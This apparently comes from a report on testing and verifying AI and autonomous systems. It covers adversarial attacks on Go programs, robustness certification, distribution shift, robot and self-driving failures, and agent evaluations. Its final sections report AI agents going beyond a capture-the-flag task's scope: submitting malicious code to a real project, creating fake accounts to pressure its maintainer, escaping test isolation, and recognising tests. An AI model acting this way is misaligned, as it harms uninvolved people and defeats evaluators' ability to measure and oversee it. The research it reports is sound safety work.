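The defences work against the attacks they were built for. After the first defence, Wang and colleagues' original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo with only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

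The nine-round defence made attacks harder. The last-round attacker needed 26% of the computation used to train the defended program. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% and won often at 512 visits, but hardly ever at 4,096. In most rounds, the program learned to beat all the earlier attackers, and the next attacker found another variation on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly and does not have to train an attacker.

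The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge large rings correctly. But a different architecture may still help. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced the probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games published by Wang and colleagues, not against an attacker trained on the new network. Every defence in the table also did much better against old attacks than against new ones, so the 24% is probably too low.

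The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, but there seems to be no published test of them against newly trained attackers. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go is in some ways easy for a defender, because an attacker can only make legal moves.

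### Which disturbances to defend against

Robust control also assumes the worst case. A proof that a control loop survives every gust up to a certain strength also covers gusts timed by a malicious opponent. Assuming the worst case is practical because physics limits the strength of gusts, the weight of loads and the length of delays.

The set of possible disturbances in Go is even clearer, since the rules define every legal move. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to check one by one, and nobody has found an invariant that would prove a program like KataGo safe from blunders.

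For images and text, there is no defined set of all the inputs an attacker could use. Researchers usually certify classifiers against small changes to every colour value because that set is easy to write down, but attackers don't have to stay inside it. Suppose a sticker covers 1% of an image and changes the colour values there by half their range. The total change, measured as in randomised smoothing, is about 19, while the certificate in the earlier example reached only 1.16. The sticker is also far outside the set covered by certificates that limit each value to a change of 8/255. Rotating a road sign or photographing it in different light can take an image outside both sets too.

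Text has no natural measure of how large a change is. Adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A certificate of robustness to synonym swaps therefore leaves out most of what an attacker could write. Defences for language models have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

### Certified and attack-tested robustness

Researchers report a network's robustness to small changes in two ways. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed change causes an error. Attack-tested robustness is the share for which a set of attacks fails to find such a change. The network's true robustness is at least the certified figure and at most the attack-tested one, so better verifiers and attacks can only narrow the gap.

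The standard comparison uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that labels about 94% of unaltered images correctly and about 74% under a standard set of attacks. The certified accuracy for changes of this size in the 2026 verification competition was 35.5%.

The 74% and 35.5% figures belong to different networks, so the gap between them does not mean that undiscovered attacks exist for half of the images in the first figure. The second network's developers trained it to be easy to verify. The tools left few checks on such networks unfinished, so the networks' true robustness cannot be much higher than the certified figures. For networks trained only to resist attacks, the tools usually cannot produce useful certificates, and the true figure could be anywhere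 below the attack-tested one.

Past results give some reason to distrust robustness figures that developers obtain by attacking their own defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new uncertified defences for image classifiers, and broke six completely and one partly with attacks designed for them. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues did the same to all 13 defences they examined. The standard attacks used today are much stronger as a result, so a figure obtained with them deserves more trust than one from 2018, but it still shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

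### What a failed search proves

One failing run refutes the claim that a system always meets its specification, provided that the disturbances lie within the stated set and the failure is real. A simulator can produce failures that would not happen on the road, for instance because its simulated tyres have too little grip, so engineers try to reproduce the run on the real system or at least in a more accurate model. Failures in Go are easy to reproduce because the game records are public, and people have repeated the attack by hand.

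A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The separately trained attacker in Tseng and colleagues' experiments stopped improving with a 4% win rate against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits. The last-round attacker beat the same program 42% of the time, even when the program searched 16 times as much. A tester who had only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the program was nearly safe at 4,096 visits. Three earlier versions of the program had also looked fairly robust until the last-round attacker beat them. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

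A search that finds no failure becomes strong evidence if the tester knows what it covered. Suppose the lead car brakes at a constant rate between 0 and 8 m/s², and the tester tries rates 0.5 m/s² apart, which takes 17 runs. If the smallest safety margin changes by at most 5 metres for each 1 m/s² change in the rate, then no untested rate has a margin more than 1.25 metres below that of the nearest tested one. If the lowest margin in the 17 runs is 3 metres, the tests prove that the rule holds for every constant rate in the range.

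This requires few variables and a justified limit on how fast the margin can change, which is realistic for a short control law but not for a language model reading camera frames. If the lead car's rate can change at each of *OVERT*'s 55 time steps, trying the same 17 rates at every step would take about 5 × 10⁶⁷ runs. Larger problems have measures of coverage, such as the share of the state space a search has visited, but Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how safe a system is when no failure has been found.

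A proof can sometimes rule out failures that a search could have missed, as it did for the F/A-18. The simulations alone could not show whether the aircraft could also lose control from states closer to normal flight. The Lyapunov proof ruled this out almost up to the distance from normal flight at which the simulations found a failure.

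## What happens when conditions differ from those proved or tested

The Lyapunov proof and the simulations of the F/A-18 used models of an aircraft in one configuration. If a mechanic hangs a heavy load under one wing, neither result covers the aircraft with that load.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers train or test a system and those in which people use it. The world can change, as when a road crew closes a lane. A simulator can differ from the real world, for instance by giving the tyres too much grip. An agent's own actions can also put it in unfamiliar conditions. If a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, its training data may not include views of the road from that angle. For language-model agents, testing can itself create a shift, because some models can detect that they are being tested.

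### How far the failure rate can rise

Suppose a car fails on 0.1% of its test trips, all in clear weather, and 5% of its trips in real use are in snow. If nothing else differs, the failure rate in use depends on how the car handles snow. It stays at 0.1% if snow makes no difference and rises to about 5.1% if the car fails on every snowy trip.

The general rule uses the total variation distance between two sets of conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Snow has a probability of 0 in the tests and 0.05 in use, and no other event differs by more, so the distance is 0.05. Failure is also an event, so for an unchanged system

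failure rate in use ≤ tested failure rate + total variation distance

which gives 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%.

Engineers rarely know this distance, because some of the conditions of use lie in the future and camera images are too varied to compare directly. Two collections of a million images from the same street would have almost no image in common, so comparing them image by image would put the distance near its maximum of 1. Sorting the images by weather allows a comparison but hides every difference within a category, such as a new type of road sign. The result can be far below the true distance, while the rule requires a figure that is no lower than it.

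The bound is also very loose for rare failures. In the earlier cruise-control example, roads were wet on three trips in 100 instead of the simulator's one, which tripled the failure rate from 4 to 12 in 10 million. The distance in that example is 0.02, so the bound only guarantees a failure rate below about 2%. A limit on ratios gives a tighter bound. If no condition is more than three times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate can at most triple. But the tests must then include every condition that occurs in use, because the ratio is infinite for any condition they left out.

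A robust-control proof holds for every condition in its uncertainty set, however often each one occurs. The braking theorem for brakes that deliver at least 3 m/s² holds whether roads are wet on one trip in 100 or on all of them. It guarantees nothing on ice, where the brakes fall short of 3 m/s², so the engineer needs to estimate only how often they fall short. If that happens on one trip in 10,000 and the theorem's other assumptions hold, crashes of the kind it covers happen on at most one trip in 10,000. The engineer can measure how often the brakes fall short, but a cold winter can still make the estimate wrong.

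A proof can cover a shift in conditions only if it includes a model of that shift. For brakes, the model is a range of numbers. For images, Haoze Wu and colleagues trained a generator network in 2022 to reproduce a given kind of change, then verified a classifier against everything the generator could produce, much as Katz and colleagues did for runway images. The competition run by Ladner and colleagues still includes a benchmark on distribution shift.

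### Errors that lead to more errors

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. A good driver seldom drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a small deviation can lead the learner into states the expert rarely visited, where it predicts less accurately and deviates further.

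Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded the damage in 2010. Let each step cost 0 if it goes well and 1 if it goes badly, and let ε be the average rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits. Over H steps, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the result, the extra cost is at most about εH², and never more than H. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is

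0.001 × 100² = 10

If every mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the total would be 0.1.

In the worst case, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance afterwards. If the car never recovers from that mistake, it loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10 steps. If the same errors are spread evenly over the trip and the car still never recovers, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. A test on recorded driving would measure an error rate of 0.001 in both cases.

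DAgger, also from Ross and Bagnell's group, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many experiments in which such methods did better than behaviour cloning, but notes that the benefit may not come from shorter chains of errors. In the worst case DAgger cannot help, because advice about later steps is no use to a car already in a ditch. But the worst case may be uncommon. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that behaviour cloning often works in practice, and finds that the benchmarks then in use were too easy to show compounding errors.

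The problem can be much worse when actions are continuous, like steering angles. Suppose a plant halves any deviation x at each step without control, and an expert's command of −0.3x reduces it to a fifth instead. The expert keeps every recorded deviation within 0.001, so a learner that picks up the wrong rule, +0.6x, differs from the expert by at most 0.0009 in the recordings. But under the learner's control, a deviation grows by 10% at each step, from 0.001 to about 14 after 100 steps.

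The plant here is stable, both alone and with the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that even then, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It also found that expert data with good coverage prevents this growth. In the example, recordings with deviations of 1 would reveal a difference of 0.9 between the two rules. Deliberately disturbing the expert during recording is one way to get such data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends it, arguing that a better learning procedure alone cannot avoid the exponential growth.

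### Robots in slightly different rooms

Several groups have measured how robots with learned controllers respond to small changes. They often test π0.5, a network from the company Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), a real robot running π0.5 tried two tasks ten times under each of four conditions.

| Successes out of 10 | Moving a cucumber | Handing over a flower |
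|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 9 | 9 |
| Different lighting | 7 | 5 |
| Different background | 7 | 2 |
| Extra objects nearby | 4 | 3 |

The extra objects cut the combined success rate from 90% to 35%. If they had no effect, a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The paper's own model fell from 85% to 25% in the same test. With the extra objects, the two models succeeded 7 and 5 times out of 20, which is too close to rank them.

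A learned policy can also do worse when an object is moved. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on household tasks and shifted a target table by 30 centimetres. The average task score fell from 70% to 40% with π0.5, and from about 87% to 73% with the paper's own policy. If a hand-written controller received the table's position as a number, the shift would change only that number. A policy that works from images has to infer the position, and its training may have covered only a few positions.

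In tests with *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a collection of simulated environments, the learned policy π0.5 succeeded 2% of the time when the robot's wrist camera was covered and 20% when the other camera was covered. A classical controller can also lose a sensor, but its designer knows from the formula which sensors the controller depends on.

Rewording the instruction also has a large effect. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrases reduced the success rate of a two-armed version of π0.5 by 64% relative to its normal level, and random English words reduced it by 91%. The success rate of ACT, an older type of policy, hardly changed under any rewording, but this was probably because ACT did not use the instruction, and robustness of that kind has little value.

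Small samples weaken most of these experiments. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) reduces the effect of chance by pairing each run under changed conditions with a matching run under normal ones. To find where the changes cause failures, it examines only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded and the run under changed conditions failed. It tests four kinds of change at three levels of severity, with 20 pairs per task and condition, so a single pair can still shift a result by five percentage points.

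The researchers also chose the changes themselves. The results show that these policies are sensitive to details that people would barely notice, but estimating a failure rate for a particular home would also require knowing how often tables move and how people phrase their requests there.

### From simulation to reality

Many robots learn by trial and error in simulation because real trials are slow and break things. Errors in the simulator do more harm in training than in testing, because training rewards any behaviour that works in the simulator, including behaviour that relies on the errors. For example, if simulated objects have too much friction, a robot hand can learn a grip that is too loose for real ones.

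A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's friction, masses, delays and lighting at random during training, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range of variation. In 2018 OpenAI trained a policy this way to make a robot hand turn a block to requested orientations. On the real hand, the policy typically completed 13 turns in a row before failing, while a policy trained without randomisation typically completed none.

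The range of variation resembles an uncertainty set, but training only samples from it and usually rewards average performance. If a car trains with brakes that deliver between 3 and 8 m/s², it may still crash at 3.2, because cases near the bottom of the range contribute little to the average. The training gives no assurance about ice, where the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s². Widening the range makes the car more cautious on dry roads, as in the braking proof. Randomisation also doesn't prepare the car for effects that the simulator lacks.

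Comparisons with real hardware suggest that simulators are better at revealing which changes in conditions cause trouble than at predicting success rates. *Colosseum V2* compared simulation with hardware on five tasks and found that simulation captured the overall trends across changes but did not perfectly predict the hardware success rates. These trends are enough to decide which weakness to fix first, but showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand runs requires an accurate estimate of its failure rate.

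### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo had to withdraw its driverless cars from freeways twice in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes 13 cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both.

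In June the company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and expanded help from remote staff. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that riders could take freeway routes again from 29 July, first in Phoenix.

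The problem came back in the autumn. Recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Waymo said the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026).

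Waymo then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned police officers' hand signals, and the company had already completed that software update on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a fix for the other, which concerned closed lanes. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways, except for tests with a specialist behind the wheel. Before lifting its ban, California wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

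The June update did not solve the problem, since there were 11 known entries in the 40 days to 9 November. There were 13 in April and May, but judging whether the update helped would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period. Engineers can check a fix against the closures that caused the earlier failures, but the next road crew may arrange its cones differently. The regulator is also asking whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the known violations came after it.

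The incidents were not independent. Five of the April entries happened on one day, and all seven of the May entries on another. The cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to as well. Waymo's low crash rates did not reveal the problem, because they cover surface streets and none of these entries ended in a crash.

Keeping the cars off freeways limits them to conditions for which the company has better evidence, just as a speed limit keeps an aircraft within the range that a proof covers. It does not make the cars better at recognising a closed lane. Waymo also restricted where its cars could drive after recalling software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026).

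### Error margins from past predictions

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for the next prediction. For example, a car might predict where the vehicle ahead will be in one second. Engineers collect 99 of these predictions, measure how far off each was, and sort the errors. If the 95th smallest is 1.2 metres, the next error will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95%, so the car can add 1.2 metres to its safety gap.

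The proof assumes only that every ordering of the 100 errors, old and new, is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and 95 of the 100 places fall within the margin. The method works for any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, though the margin is wide if the predictor is bad.

Distribution shift violates the assumption. If all the recorded predictions come from clear weather, the guarantee does not apply in snow. The earlier rule still limits the loss, so a total variation distance of 0.05 reduces the guaranteed 95% to 90%, but engineers would again have to know the distance. The car can also cause a shift by leaving a larger gap, which leads other drivers to cut in more often than they did when the errors were recorded.

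Even without a shift, the 95% is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the predictions are made at night and all the misses happen then, the margin is right for only half of the night predictions. A trip also involves many predictions, so to cover a whole trip, engineers have to record the largest error on each of 99 trips. This takes far more driving and gives a wider margin.

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version that does not require exchangeability. It widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, which keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target however conditions change. But it widens the margin only after a miss, so it cannot prevent a collision caused by the first error in snow.

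### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that a car validated under particular conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still hold and work out how any change affects safe operation. A sensor and a threshold may be enough to check rain or speed, but for camera images, engineers usually train a detector to score how unusual each input is.

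A network's estimate of how probable an input is can be badly wrong. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks to make such estimates for images, using small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks then assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. One explanation is that smooth, simple images score highly whatever they show.

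Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 frames, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. At ten frames a second, there would be a false alarm about every two seconds. Requiring several flagged frames in a row removes many false alarms if they are isolated, but delays the response.

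Detection would also address only part of the freeway problem. A detector might have helped when Waymo's software failed to recognise a construction zone. But in cases where the software put too much weight on avoiding another hazard, the car could have recognised everything in view and still chosen the wrong lane.

Some theorists build the option of stopping into the policy. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation learners with this option and seeks guarantees that hold however the plant's behaviour changes. The learner needs expert demonstrations from the old conditions and recordings from the new ones, although the new recordings need not be labelled with correct actions. Because it needs those recordings, it cannot protect the first car to meet a new kind of road closure. Stopping must also be safe, which is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm above a table but not for a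 car in the middle lane of a freeway.

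## Evaluations and incidents of general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the controls of a car. It works through a task in many steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The braking proof relied on equations, known limits and a precise specification, which nobody can supply for a general-purpose agent.

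A general-purpose AI agent interacts with websites, other programs and people, and no equation predicts how a stranger will answer an email. Its inputs have no useful limits either, because a realistic set would have to contain every web page and message the agent might read. The specification is also incomplete. An instruction such as "find the hidden file" states the goal but omits almost everything the agent must not do on the way. People fill that gap with common sense, which nobody has written down as a formula that a verifier could check. Proofs about language models cover only small models or narrow sets of changes to the input, so the evidence about agents comes from tests and incidents.

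### How an agent evaluation works

An evaluation needs a task, an environment, a scoring rule and a number of runs. In a capture-the-flag test, a common kind of cybersecurity evaluation, the task is to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. An agent application gives the model the task, then carries out each command the model writes and returns the result, until the model finishes or runs out of turns. A program can then check whether the model found the right flag. For behaviour with no single right answer, evaluators often have a second language model read the log, called a transcript, and classify what the agent did. Models choose their words partly at random, so evaluators repeat the task and report the share of runs with each outcome.

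The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced AI models. Its paper *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. One clear example is enough to show that a model has a capability or that it can misbehave, but a measured rate of misbehaviour generalises only to situations that resemble the test.

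### Sixteen right answers in a row

Most published scores give the share of tasks that a model gets right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how much lower the score is when the model has to be right every time. The test has 136 groups of four similar questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would get a whole group right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times.

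The best five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they would get all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole groups.

The top five models got 86% of the groups right. Their single-try average of 96.9% would imply only about 60% if errors were independent, but a model tends to fail the same question repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% of the time on four tries in a row. Rewording a question or changing its picture affects the results much more than repeating it. For the best 12 models, the share of whole groups they got right was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than it would be if failures were independent across the four versions. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore learns more from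 new variations of a task than from repeats of the same one.

Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one group of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions together produced only 11. Voting among several models would not have helped on that version. Independently written programs also failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

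These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. People also made mistakes. Those who answered one question from each group, once and without tools, were right 91% of the time, and nobody tested them for consistency. The models' errors are still relevant to an agent that steers by camera, because about 73% of them came from misreading an image, and longer reasoning did little to prevent those misreadings. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its share of fully correct groups from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

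### Fifty steps in a row

The questions in that test take a single answer, whereas an agent's task may take dozens of steps. If each step succeeds with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing 50 steps is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

Both assumptions can be wrong. If all the errors fell in the same 2% of tasks, the agent would complete the other 98%. The agent might also correct some of its errors. If it corrected nine out of ten, it would leave an uncorrected error on only 0.2% of steps and complete about 90% of 50-step tasks. Error correction also helps make classical feedback loops reliable. However, an agent can't undo some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message to the wrong person.

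Evaluators have to run whole tasks because the success rate of single steps does not determine the success rate of the task. Kelly and colleagues cite long-task evaluations in which reliable completion fell sharply as tasks grew longer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If none of the thousand queries produces a failure, the 3/n rule implies only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same thousand queries.

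Some evaluations use the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, even if it would do so only once in a billion tries. They can therefore measure whether one query came closer to failure than another when both produced harmless answers, as they can with the miss distance in a falsification search.

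The forecast has four steps:

1. Calculate the probability p of the harmful answer for each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

A branch of statistics called extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values of many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. A straight line here means that log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the factor is one half:

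| Number of queries | Highest probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

A tester who sends each of 1,000 queries once will almost certainly see no failure. But if the trend holds, the worst of a million queries will produce the harmful answer about a third of the time.

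Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest ten.

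They also forecast whether any of tens of thousands of sets of developer instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 when no instructions in the test sample had led to such a choice, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does with real tools.

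The method assumes that queries in real use come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it does not cover an opponent who adapts to the model, as KataGo's attackers did. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test sample, so extrapolating to billions of queries relies on a trend that nobody has checked at that scale. Long agent tasks would also require more computation. The probability of a harmful action depends on everything the tools return during the task, so researchers would usually have to estimate it by running the task many times.

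### Systems that recognise a test

Every method described so far assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use under the same conditions. Even software with no learned components can violate this assumption. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and to run their full pollution controls only during those tests. Engineers had written that rule into the software, where investigators could look for it. A language model may have learned from its training what tests look like, without any such line of code for investigators to find.

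Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of the runs it does not recognize as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. Running more tests does not correct this error, just as it does not correct the error from an inaccurate simulator.

A test can also overstate the danger, because an agent that treats its surroundings as simulated may take an action that it would avoid if real people could be harmed. The institute found both problems when it investigated an incident in its own tests.

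### The July incident and its replay

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task. UK AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

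A score that records only whether the agent found the flag would not have shown any of this. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July by noticing unusual data transfers.

The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the malicious submission. Agent applications often replace a long transcript with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from that moment, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. In the replay, a separate language model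 without internet access invented the result of every command, so nothing reached the outside world.

The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked the model questions about its situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not all of these runs ended with a harmful action.

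A model's answers to questions about a situation are poor evidence of what it will do in that situation. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear gaps between their answers and their behaviour.

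Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. Every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion encourages it. They had no access to the training process, however, and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

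### From one incident to a rate

All the replays start at the same unusual moment, so they do not show how often agents reach it. To study the behaviour more widely, the researchers wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target, and began every run with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. They then counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

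| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
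| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In the table, six of eight models from two companies attempted something similar to the July attack, so that attack was not a freak event. The rates apply to an agent that is stuck on a hacking task and running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The same model may have a very different rate when helping someone with a spreadsheet.

The two zeros are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly gave better reasons, but its zero comes from only three runs in each of 100 scenarios. If all 300 runs were independent, its true rate in such scenarios would probably be below 1%. If repeats of a scenario tend to give similar results, as they did with Kelly and colleagues' questions, the bound is closer to 3%.

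That evidence is weaker still when a model recognizes the test. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Suppose that a model suspected a test in 80% of its 300 runs, and that this suspicion alone stopped it from attacking. Only the other 60 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 60 runs without an attack are compatible with an attack rate of up to 5%.

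Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much of the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. The published rates fit either explanation. Separating the two would require tests that the newer models cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or records of similar situations in actual use.

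For GPT-6 Astra, the 32% figure may instead overstate what it would do on a real network, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. The researchers nonetheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because the model in the July incident also described its targets as simulated when they were real. They add that OpenAI found signs of models treating their surroundings as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real use.

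Much of this analysis relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model arrives at an action. A model might also recognise a test without writing about it, so the 2% figure for Mythos 5 could be too low.

### Tests connected to the real internet

A simulated test can affect real people if its isolation fails. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet.

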